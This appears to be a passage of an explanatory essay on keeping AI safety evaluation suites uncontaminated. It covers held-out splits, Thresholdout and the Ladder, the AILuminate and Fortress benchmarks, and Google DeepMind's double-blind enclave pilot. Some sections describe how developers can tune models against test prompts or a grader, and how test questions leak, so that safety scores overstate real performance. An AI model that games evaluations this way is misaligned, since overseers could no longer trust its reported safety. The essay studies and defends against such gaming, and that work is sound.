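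There is little direct evidence on safety suites. Some studies from 2025 and 2026 compare public prompts with new ones, but the new prompts differ in other ways too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best performer on the public prompts, had 91.0% accuracy on them and 33.8% on the new ones. That gap is too wide to be due to chance, but the public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid the harm in an innocent-looking context. A guardrail that had seen neither set would probably also have done worse on the new one.

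*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even steeper fall. One widely used filter got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data, but an F1 score of zero on 200 examples that were new to it. F1 combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Memorisation alone is a less likely explanation for a score of zero, since even a filter that had memorised much of its test should recognise a few new attacks of the same type. The second set may have contained attacks of a type the filter wasn't built to catch. *GuardNet* also proposes a competing filter, so its choice of comparisons calls for some caution.

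For full language models, *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) offers a better-controlled comparison. It compared the original AIR-BENCH prompts from 2024 with a refreshed set, using only English prompts and the same grader and scoring method. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both sets, and only two other models did slightly better on the new prompts. The refreshed prompts were more modern, so a lower score could reflect harder questions. The perfect scores are encouraging but hard to interpret, because refusals get full marks and a model that refused everything would also score perfectly.

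These results make it plausible that public safety suites are contaminated, but they don't show by how much. A cleaner study would have the same people write all the prompts at once, publish a random half, and compare how models trained a year later perform on each half.

### Fixing what the release suite finds

Suppose one of the 600 questions is about methotrexate, which people with arthritis take once a week, and the model tells the customer to take it every day, a mistake that can kill. Someone might object that keeping the release suite clean means leaving a deadly fault unfixed, and that no measurement is worth a customer's life.

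The developers should fix the fault, but they can't then count the same question as evidence that the model is safe. The chain moves the methotrexate question and any close variants into the development suite and tells the developers what went wrong. They train the model on weekly medicines in general, then rerun the development suite to see whether anything else has broken. Meanwhile, the outside pharmacists write new questions about weekly medicines for the next release test, without seeing the training examples.

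If the chain moved only the 54 failed questions out of the release suite, the unimproved model would score 100% on what remained. So when the chain moves a topic to the development suite, it should move the questions the model passed as well as the ones it failed, and it should draw the replacements from the same kind of customer enquiry as the originals.

New questions are also safer for customers. Six hundred questions are a small sample of what people will ask, so if one of them gets fatal advice, similar questions outside the suite probably do too. A developer who patches only the methotrexate question may leave the same mistake in place for other weekly medicines, and the suite would no longer reveal it.

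There isn't always time for this. If customers are already using the model, the chain should block its answers about methotrexate doses that same day and send people to a pharmacist while the developers work on a proper fix. If the new questions aren't ready by the launch date, the chain can delay the launch. It can also go ahead with the old suite, provided it tells whoever makes the decision that the developers have tuned against some of the suite's questions.

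## How often a held-out suite can be used before its score misleads

Ideally, the chain would keep the outside pharmacists' suite in a "vault" until the end, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises, and run it once on the finished model. But a good suite takes weeks to write, and the chain will want a score for every serious candidate. Choosing the candidate with the best score inflates the winner's score even if nobody trains on the items. The size of this effect depends on the size of the suite and the number of candidates.

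### Picking the luckiest version

Suppose the pharmacists have expanded the suite to 1,000 items, and the model mishandles 4% of what customers ask. It should fail about 40 items, but a different 1,000 would give a slightly different count. The usual size of that difference is the standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0062, or 0.62 percentage points

Suppose the developers make 20 versions, all with a true failure rate of 4%, and ship the one with the best score. If the errors in the 20 scores are independent, the best score is on average about 1.87 standard errors better than the true rate. With a standard error of 0.62 percentage points, the shipped version appears to fail 4 − 1.87 × 0.62 ≈ 2.8% of the time, but it still fails 4% of the time for customers. If the chain accepts anything up to 3%, a single version has about a 6% chance of passing by luck, and the chance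 that at least one of the 20 passes is about 70%.

In practice the errors won't be independent, because twenty versions of one model share most of their training and tend to fail the same items. If the sample happens to be easy, it is easy for all of them, so that luck doesn't add to the gain from choosing the best score. When the errors in any two scores have correlation ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75 it halves, and the best version scores about 3.4%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are highly similar and that this similarity allows a test set to be reused more before its scores mislead. The similarity doesn't make the suite more accurate, though, because an easy sample still makes all 20 versions look better than they are.

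According to the same work, a test set can also be reused more when the models are more accurate. This holds for error measured in percentage points, but the relative error can still be large when harms are rare. If 20 independent versions each have a true failure rate of 0.5%, each should fail about five of 1,000 items. The best-scoring version fails only about 1.4 on average, so its score understates the true failure rate more than threefold. There is about a one-in-eight chance that at least one version gets a perfect score.

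The simplest remedy is to choose between versions on the development suite and run only the chosen version on the held-out one. If testers must use the held-out suite for both choosing and reporting, they can split it at random, choose on one half and report the score on the other. With 500 items in the reported half, the standard error rises to 0.88 points, but choosing the best version no longer biases the score.

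### When each query depends on the last answer

A score can mislead more when developers use each result to decide what to try next than when they only pick the best version. Suppose they test 20 small changes to the model's standing instructions, none of which makes any difference to customers overall. By luck, ten of the changes each lower the number of failed items by two, and the other ten each raise it by two. Shipping one of the ten that lowered it would make the model look two failures better. Combining all ten could take the count from 40 to 20, if their effects add up. That whole drop would be due to luck, because developers chose the ten changes by their earlier scores on the same suite.

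Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis: each query to the data may depend on the answers to earlier ones. A query here is any request for an average over the suite, such as one version's failure rate. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, give the number of items needed to keep every answer close to the truth. Turning their results round gives the error to expect from k queries on n items:

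| How the developers query the suite | Error grows roughly as | With n = 1,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| They fix all the queries in advance | √(ln k / n) | 6.8 points |
| They choose each query after seeing exact earlier answers | Up to √(k / n) | 32 points |
| They choose each query after seeing answers with noise added | k^(1/4) / √n | 10 points |

These figures leave out constants and describe worst cases, so they are useful mainly for comparison. For example, a 4% failure rate can be understated by at most 4 points, not 32. The error from adaptive querying is nearly five times the error from fixed querying in this example, and the gap widens as k grows. Adding random noise to the answers removes much of this extra error. The noise makes each answer a little less accurate, but it hides the small chance differences that developers would otherwise accumulate. *Calibrating Noise to Variance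 in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) describes a method that adds less noise when results vary less from item to item, down to a set minimum. That would suit a safety suite where nearly every item passes.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a simulation in which reusing a held-out set produced a convincing false result. The data were 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, split equally into training and held-out sets. Because the labels were random, no classifier could be expected to label more than 50% of new examples correctly. The simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on each set. Comparing the two scores would not have exposed the error, because the analyst had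 used the held-out set to choose the attributes.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data, or holdout. For the pharmacy, a gatekeeper outside the development team would run it like this:

1. The developers submit a version of the model along with its failure rate on data they can see.
2. The gatekeeper works out the failure rate on the hidden items and checks whether the two rates differ by more than a threshold, which includes some random noise.
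3. If they don't, the gatekeeper sends the developers' own figure back. The developers learn only that it roughly holds up.
4. If they do, the gatekeeper sends the hidden failure rate with noise added, takes one off a fixed budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the gatekeeper stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is two points and the budget is five. A version fails 3% of the visible items and 4.1% of the hidden ones. The gap is below the threshold, so the developers see the visible score, 3%. The next version fails 1% of the visible items and 4.5% of the hidden ones. This gap is above the threshold, so they see a figure close to the hidden score, perhaps 4.2%, and the budget falls to four.

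The protection comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one person's record. With suitable noise, replacing a single item in the suite would barely change the probability of any answer. The developers therefore can't learn much about that item, however cleverly they choose their queries. In principle, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of items, provided the budget for cases of overfitting grows more slowly than the square of the number of items.

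The proven guarantee requires far too many test items to be practical for a safety team. The theorem requires about 55 million items to keep 100 answers within five points of the truth with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the values in the proof for direct use. In their simulation they used looser settings with 10,000 hidden items, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63%.

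The pharmacy would need to adapt the first step too. Its development suite is full of old failures, so the visible and hidden rates would differ even without overfitting, and the budget would soon run out. The developers could submit a prediction instead, because the method works with any starting estimate. The gatekeeper could also use a one-sided version, which uses up the budget only when the hidden result is worse than predicted.

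A related method, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers to queries such as "Is the failure rate above 3%?" and limits how many times the bad answer can come up. For 20 queries with at most two bad answers, there are only 211 possible sequences of replies, compared with about 10⁶⁰ for 20 exact failure counts. Having fewer possible sequences limits the ways the suite can influence the next version.

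Both methods give a safety team coarse answers and a limit on bad results. A "3%" from Thresholdout could mean nearly 5%, which may be accurate enough for deciding whether to keep working on a version. Before release, the team should get the exact figure once, after it has made all its choices.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for public competitions, where contestants submit entries again and again and watch their scores. The organiser first sets a step size, say one percentage point, and then handles each entry as follows:

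1. Work out the entry's failure rate on the hidden data.
2. If it beats the best published rate by more than one step, round it to the nearest step and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Applied to five versions of the pharmacy model, it would give these results:

| Version | Failure rate on the hidden suite | What the developers see |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2% | 6% |
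| B | 5.4% | 6% |
| C | 4.7% | 5% |
| D | 7.9% | 5% |
| E | 3.8% | 4% |

Under the Ladder, the organiser doesn't report small gains, so a contestant can't build on lucky ones. With one-point steps, the published rate can improve only about 100 times, however many entries there are. For k entries and n items, the worst-case error scales roughly as (ln k / n)^(1/3), so it hardly depends on the number of entries, but the cube root makes extra items less useful. For 1,000 items and 100 entries, the formula gives about 17 points, compared with 10 for added noise, and the Ladder's error becomes the smaller of the two only after more than a thousand entries. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the dependence on n from a power of 1/3 to 0.4 by adding randomness.

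Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with an attack that submits random guesses at 4,000 hidden labels, keeps the guesses that score better than chance and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard the score soon rose well above 50%, though the vote did no better than chance on other labels. The Ladder's score showed only a small bias. They then used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real entries from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The rankings hardly changed, so the protection had very little effect on honest contestants.

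A second version of the Ladder needs no fixed step. It compares two models item by item and publishes a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. If a new pharmacy version fixes 15 items and breaks eight, the net gain is seven items and the standard error is about √23 ≈ 4.8, so the gatekeeper would publish the score. This test relies on a normal approximation that Blum and Hardt trust only when failure rates aren't too close to zero, a condition that a good safety suite is likely to break.

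Version D in the table shows a more serious problem, because it is much worse than version C, yet the developers see the same 5%. The Ladder tracks the best result so far, which is what a competition needs, but a release decision concerns one particular version. A safety team that borrows the method should report "no clear improvement" instead of repeating the old score, and should measure the chosen version exactly before release. Teams that share a suite should also count their runs together. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

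### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

These methods guard against worst cases, but researchers who have looked for damage from reusing a test set in practice have mostly not found it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had tested models on for almost ten years. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran old and new models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

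The drops in accuracy on the new tests do not fit the pattern expected from years of tuning on the same pictures. Tuning should have made later models lose the most, since their developers had more past results to learn from, but the better models lost less and the order of the models barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older one fell from 93.5% to 85.2%. Each point gained on the old test came with about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet.

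Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder than the originals. They made three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, varying only how readily crowd workers had matched each picture to its label. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the hardest set and the easiest, and the models did about two points better on the easiest set than on the original test. The researchers couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's original score by roughly the same amount. To test for that, they would have needed old and new pictures drawn at random from one pool.

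Kaggle competitions provide that random split. Contestants see their scores on the public part of a test set during the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Even among the top tenth of entries, where overfitting should be worst, the effect was usually less than one point of accuracy. One speech-recognition contest had 24,263 entries and only 3,171 public test examples. The worst-case formula √(k / n) gives an error of more than 100 points there, which is too large to be a useful limit. Among the top entries, private scores were about one point higher than public scores.

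This contradicts *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an early theoretical paper that cited Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting. The disagreement may arise because final rankings often change a lot. When many entries have nearly equal scores, a little noise can reorder them without any overfitting.

One plausible explanation is that the contestants' models were similar, which reduces the gain from choosing between them. Another is that people ignore tiny improvements, and Blum and Hardt point out that anyone who does so is in effect following the Ladder. Automated searches may be more likely to act on such improvements. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined programs that search for good training settings. In about 40% of runs, the program settled on worse settings than it had already found, which the paper calls overtuning. A team that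 lets AI agents tune its model therefore shouldn't rely too heavily on the record of human contestants.

### Whether safety suites can take as much reuse

In one respect, a safety suite should stay reliable through more uses than a Kaggle test set. Kaggle contestants can see the test inputs and lack only the answers, while the pharmacy's developers have less to work with if they receive only a score, because they can't see the questions.

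An error of one percentage point is minor for an image classifier that is right 80% of the time, but it matters more in safety work. For a pharmacy chain that requires a 98% pass rate, it can mean that 3% of answers are unsafe when the chain believes 2% are. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for preventing overfitting. On a suite of that size, a model with a 4% failure rate fails about 400 items, and one with a 0.1% failure rate fails about ten. A lucky change that removes five failures would halve the 0.1% rate but barely change the 4% rate.

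Test items can also be less independent than they look. One of the unusual competitions in the Kaggle study had about 4,000 test examples, but they were all brain recordings from seven people. A safety suite with 1,000 items reworded from 20 scenarios has a similar weakness, because one lucky fix may turn 50 failures into passes.

One reassuring finding, emphasised in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), is that the order of models on ImageNet and Kaggle held up on new data. Order is enough for choosing the best model, but a release rule depends on the failure rate itself. ImageNet accuracy fell by more than ten points while the order stayed almost the same. Reuse probably didn't cause that fall, but anyone who had used the old score to predict performance on slightly harder questions would still have been wrong.

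The biggest difference is that Kaggle contestants get back only a score, whereas safety teams usually want to train on the failures. A count of failures out of 1,000 items carries at most about 10 bits of information. A list of which 40 items failed carries about 240 bits, even without the text of the questions. The Kaggle results therefore support reusing a suite that returns only scores, but not one whose failed items are used for training.

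For the pharmacy, keeping the test items and replies hidden from the developers matters more than keeping the number of runs very low. The chain could allow three runs per release, each on a single version chosen with the development suite, and tell the developers only whether each version passed. If the limit is 3% and three versions each fail 4% of the time, there is about a one-in-six chance that at least one would pass by luck, assuming their errors are independent. The chain should report how many attempts came before the pass, including any that the developers describe as trial runs.

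## Keeping held-out suites unseen: splits, access and outside evaluators

Limiting the number of runs protects a held-out suite only if its questions test something the development suite doesn't. A held-out question can present the same situation as a development question without repeating any of its sentences.

### Four strengths of separation

A held-out question can be new in its wording, its situation, its author or the setting in which someone asks it. Each kind of novelty supports a different claim about the model.

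| What is new | Pharmacy example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The capsule question again, with another brand and a fever instead of a headache | The model hasn't just memorised the wording |
| Item families | Weekly medicines, when no development question mentions one | The model is careful in situations nobody trained it on |
| Authors or sources | Real calls to a poisons helpline, when the chain's pharmacists wrote the development questions | The model's good behaviour doesn't depend on how one group of people imagines customers |
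| Settings of use | A phone line, where customers speak and hear the answer once | The model stays safe when people use it differently |

An item family is a group of items that share a template, a source or an underlying scenario. Families cause problems when a team makes its held-out suite by randomly splitting one pool of questions. Suppose the chain had saved money by using only its own pharmacists. They described 100 situations, a language model worded each one in ten ways, and a program randomly assigned 600 of the 1,000 questions to the development suite and the other 400 to the held-out suite.

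No question appears in both suites, but every held-out question has nine other wordings of the same situation. For any one question, the chance that all nine are also in the held-out suite is about 0.4⁹, or roughly one in 4,000. There is about a 99% chance that all 400 held-out questions have a near-copy that the developers can read. Even if each situation had only three wordings, about 84% of the held-out questions would have a near-copy that the developers can read.

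The chain can avoid this by dealing out situations instead of questions. Sixty situations go to the development suite and 40 to the held-out suite, each with all ten of its wordings. The score then becomes less precise than the number of questions suggests, because ten wordings of one situation tend to pass or fail together. If each family has m items and their results have correlation ρ, then n items carry about as much information as

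n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 400 questions are worth about 73. For a model that fails 4% of the time, the standard error rises from about 1 percentage point to 2.3. Adding situations therefore helps much more than adding wordings.

Deciding where one family ends and another begins takes judgement. Ibuprofen for a child and paracetamol for a child involve different drugs but the same lapse, failing to ask the child's weight. To test whether the model has learned to ask about weight, the chain can put ibuprofen on one side of the split and paracetamol on the other. To test how the model handles dangers the developers never thought of, the chain should keep all the children's doses on the same side.

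New authors matter because people who know the subject write unusually helpful questions. A pharmacist inventing a customer usually includes the fact a pharmacist would need, while a real customer leaves it out or mentions it in passing. Google suggests existing product logs as one source of test queries, which would help here if the chain has customers' permission to use them.

A change of setting is the hardest to arrange, since it requires real users or a good imitation of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried it in a pilot that Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications, and the programme combined model testing and red teaming with field testing, in which people use an application as they normally would. NIST counts users, their goals and the organisation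 around them as part of the context. By that definition, the pharmacy's model would face a new setting if care homes began using it, even if their staff typed the same questions as the pharmacy's customers.

### A 60:40 split of public benchmarks

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) is a clear example of separation by item. It studies open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Retraining one for a new task can weaken its refusals. The method computes a "safety direction" from the difference between the original model's internal states on harmful and harmless prompts, then makes a small permanent change to the retrained models along that direction.

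The researchers used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total. About 60% of each benchmark was for finding the direction, and the rest was held out for scoring. They set the patch's strength without looking at the held-out results. On one group of small Llama models, retraining had lowered the average safety score by 4.9 points, and the patch raised it by 8.5.

That gain is good evidence that the patch works on new items, but weaker evidence that it works on new kinds of request, because the prompts on both sides of each split come from the same benchmark. Han and Takahashi likewise describe the result as generalisation within a suite. They also found that, in some models, replacing the harmless prompts with Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, could reverse the patch's side effects on over-refusal or general ability.

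Public benchmarks also reuse prompts from one another, as Röttger and colleagues found in their review. A prompt from one benchmark could therefore help set the direction while a reworded version from another helps score it. A stricter test would fit the direction on ten benchmarks and score it on the other five, after removing prompts that the two groups share.

### Google's development and assurance evaluations

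A held-out set is of little use if developers can read it, so Google's published guidance separates people as well as data. Developers run development evaluations throughout training to compare the model with its launch criteria and check whether fixes have worked. A group outside the development team runs assurance evaluations, usually at the end of a milestone or training run, and the results go to governance and review. These evaluations cover Google's safety policies and dangerous capabilities such as persuasion and cyberattack. The group strictly controls the datasets and gives developers only broad findings.

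The guidance also warns against using test data to train "other classifiers", which a team could easily overlook. Suppose the pharmacy chain buys a filter to block dangerous answers, and the outside pharmacists lend the filter's maker their 600 questions to calibrate it. The model's developers still haven't seen the questions, but the filter has been trained on them, and the chain will release the model and filter together.

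Google last updated that guidance in November 2024, and its later documents use different terms. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists development evaluations, human red teaming, automated red teaming, and ethics and safety reviews. It doesn't name assurance evaluations, though it describes the list as incomplete. Specialists outside the development team do the human red teaming, and the model team still gets only their high-level findings.

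The card gives figures for its automated development evaluations, including a 10.4-point improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro in the safety of text replies. For human red teaming, it reports only that the model met the launch thresholds for child safety and otherwise performed at least as well as its predecessor. Customers comparing models therefore get content-safety percentages only from tests that developers may tune against. The Gemini 4 Argon documents that thezvi criticised also use the wording about launch thresholds, so Google seems to have kept this way of reporting.

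Under Google's arrangement, the testers don't have to defend the model they are testing. But they work for the same company as the people who do, and outsiders can't check how much detail passes between the two groups.

### Public and private halves

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, lets developers practise on one set of prompts and tests their models on another. Its AILuminate benchmark covers twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, several suppliers produced more than twice as many prompts as the benchmark needed, and the organisers split them into a public practice test and a hidden official one, each with 12,000 prompts per language.

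According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can run the practice test on their own machines with an open-source grader, or online with MLCommons' private grader. The official test uses the secret prompts and the private grader. MLCommons forbids developers to publish practice results, so a company can't advertise a score on questions it has practiced on.

If AILuminate's prompts were split at random, the practice and official halves should be equally hard, so comparing a model's scores on them can help detect contamination. A model that passes 99% of the practice prompts and 95% of the official ones has probably learned something about the practice prompts, since chance would rarely produce a gap that wide with 12,000 prompts in each half. A small gap is weaker evidence that the model learned nothing from the practice prompts, because the same suppliers wrote both halves and the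 model may have learned to recognise their style.

The grader is harder to protect. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that none of the models in the first round had been exposed to the prompts in advance or had access to the grader. But a developer can learn how the grader scores replies without having a copy of it, because the online practice test applies it to 12,000 replies. A team that runs the test often enough could tune its model to score well with that grader in particular.

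*Fortress*, from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, describes a benchmark of more than 1,010 prompts that experts wrote to draw out help with weapons, terrorism or crime. Scale AI has made 500 of them public and keeps the rest private. Each harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one on a similar topic to catch over-refusal. The leaderboard uses both public and private prompts but shows one risk score per model. If half the prompts behind a score were public, and a model had learned to refuse all of those but still gave harmful help on 20% of the rest, its combined score would be about 10%. Publishing separate scores for the public and private prompts would reveal the difference.

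Amazon and Chatterbox Labs, a testing company now part of Red Hat, tried to keep test prompts secret while testing Amazon's Nova 2 models throughout development (Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*). Staff from both companies formed a testing team, and a separate Amazon team trained the models. Chatterbox's software ran inside Amazon's network, but nobody at Amazon, including its members of the testing team, could see the prompts. After testing each version, the team told the trainers how well that version had done overall and described the jailbreak techniques (ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals).

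Those descriptions are detailed enough to train on, like the outside pharmacist's remark about children's doses. The prompts stayed held out, but the techniques became development material, so the Chatterbox scores probably overstate how well the models resist attack. Dupuy and colleagues report that the models also improved on separate internal tests. This is better evidence of a general gain, though they acknowledge that other work may have contributed. Everyone who wrote the account works for one of the two companies, so results from an independent test would make it more persuasive.

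Frequent testing revealed that two late versions with similar average attack success rates were weak against different techniques, which a single test at the end would have missed. The team also had to keep updating the grader as the models' replies changed so that its accuracy stayed above 95%.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

When evaluators send a private prompt to a company's model, it reaches the company's servers as readable text, where it might be logged and end up in later training data. Evaluators usually rely on contracts and promises that the company won't log their prompts. They could avoid the risk by running the model on their own machines, but they would need its weights, the numbers that training produces. Companies rarely share a leading model's weights because anyone with a copy could use the model without paying.

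In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which neither the developer nor the evaluators had to share confidential information with the other. The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), lists four partners: the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

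The test ran in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The technical report, by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), *Double Blind Evals*, sets out a procedure with seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and any code for marking the replies.
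2. One of them starts the enclave on a cloud service. That party can switch the enclave off but can't look inside.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed record of its software and compares it with the software it agreed to trust.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions. Each can then write code without seeing the other's real model or prompts.
5. Each party uploads its secrets and its code to the enclave, blacking out any part of the code that it wants to keep confidential.
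6. Each reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Nothing runs until both sides agree.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they chose, or to both.

The signed record in step 3 contains hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing a file in any way almost certainly changes its hash. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip uses this number to sign the hashes, and the manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature came from a genuine chip. If someone added a line to the software to copy prompts to a log, the hashes would no longer match, and the evaluator would refuse to send anything.

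In the first test, Google DeepMind kept the model weights. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the replies, which its staff then marked. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies. However, the pilot didn't achieve everything in the design, and the technical report describes the gaps.

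| What the evaluator needs to know | What supports it | What the evaluator still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine and encrypts its memory | The manufacturer's certificate | That the chip's secrets and the manufacturer's keys haven't leaked |
| The enclave runs the agreed software | The signed hashes | Google, whose services signed and verified the record, and some software that outsiders can't rebuild to check its hash |
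| The model's code doesn't copy the prompts out | Code review and limits on what the code can do | Google's own libraries, which the evaluators couldn't fully inspect |
| The weights are the ones customers use | Nothing in the procedure | Google's word |

An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud company, assuming that company doesn't collude with the chip's manufacturer. In this test the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and was the company AVERI wanted to keep from reading the prompts. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it couldn't inspect all the code. The pilot probably made an accidental leak much less likely than a contract alone would, but it protects less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to read the prompts. Running the same test on another company's cloud, with an independent service verifying the hashes, would partly fix that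 weakness.

Encryption also can't fix a poor test. If the 600 pharmacy questions leave out weekly medicines, an enclave will hide that omission along with the questions. Nor can it stop evaluators from running the suite too often or a pharmacist from discussing the questions elsewhere. Trask and colleagues publish no scores, so the pilot is evidence that two organisations can test a commercial model this way, but not that the model is safe.

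Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take the most effort. They put the extra computing below 5%, so computing may not be the main obstacle. An earlier trial in 2024, involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The pilot's test of a commercial model is a big step up, but it ran on one machine, and the largest models need many at once.

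An enclave would be excessive for the pharmacy chain, because its questions aren't dangerous and it can replace them. A contract that forbids the model's supplier from keeping the prompts, plus a new set of questions for each release, would give it most of the same benefit. An enclave makes more sense for a government test about biological weapons, where a leak would do harm and few experts can write new questions.

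### Evaluators inside the company

Since September 2026, some AI companies have begun inviting outside evaluators to work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such embedded evaluators in an essay that month. On 15 October, Anthropic said that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had office space, company laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits.

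Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publishing rights and much wider access. It can also say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

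Governments had some access before this. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes American and British government teams testing its systems at several stages of development. But testing a model reveals different things from inspecting how a company built it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that outsiders should also examine the training data, the reward signals and earlier versions of the model.

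Someone with that kind of access could learn things about contamination that a score doesn't show. They could search the training data of the pharmacy's model for the 600 questions and close copies of them, and could ask who requested 2,000 examples about children's doses. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic wants evaluators' access to extend to training and safeguards.

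Working this closely also creates a new way for test questions to leak. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. To protect Anthropic's secrets, the team doesn't share what it learns with other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. But a held-out suite also requires keeping the test questions secret from Anthropic. If the people working beside the developers also wrote the tests, a careless remark could reveal what the tests cover. Evaluators would do better to have one team inspect the company and another write the test questions.

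There are also doubts about how independent these evaluators can be. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers and earlier sought significant control over what those reviewers could publish. Anthropic now says it can't veto METR's findings, and it requires evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially. Apollo Research removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company being tested. These protections are useful, but a company that chooses its evaluators can still decline to invite a difficult one back.

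A more practical worry is that there may be too few outside evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks, which Anthropic used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. He seems right about a full audit, but six people could still check whether one release suite has leaked into the training data, which is a much smaller job.

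### What official guidance asks for

The EU's *Code of Practice for general-purpose AI*, published in July 2025, calls for companies whose models pose the most serious risks to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own. It allows exceptions, for example when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is less demanding, calling for regular assessments by either independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. It also recommends that organisations document their test sets.

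Google's assurance group would fit NIST's description of internal experts, but it wouldn't count as an outside evaluator under the EU code. An internal group may be enough to keep a held-out suite's questions secret, but it is less convincing to a buyer, who has to take the company's word that the two teams are separate.

Governments have also begun writing guidance for language-model tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluation, from setting objectives onwards. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, reports that the network's members agreed on the need to evaluate whole AI systems as well as models, but not on how to do it. This matters for separation by setting, because a secret test of the model alone reveals little about an app with its own instructions, filters and customers.

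### Secret tests and public scrutiny

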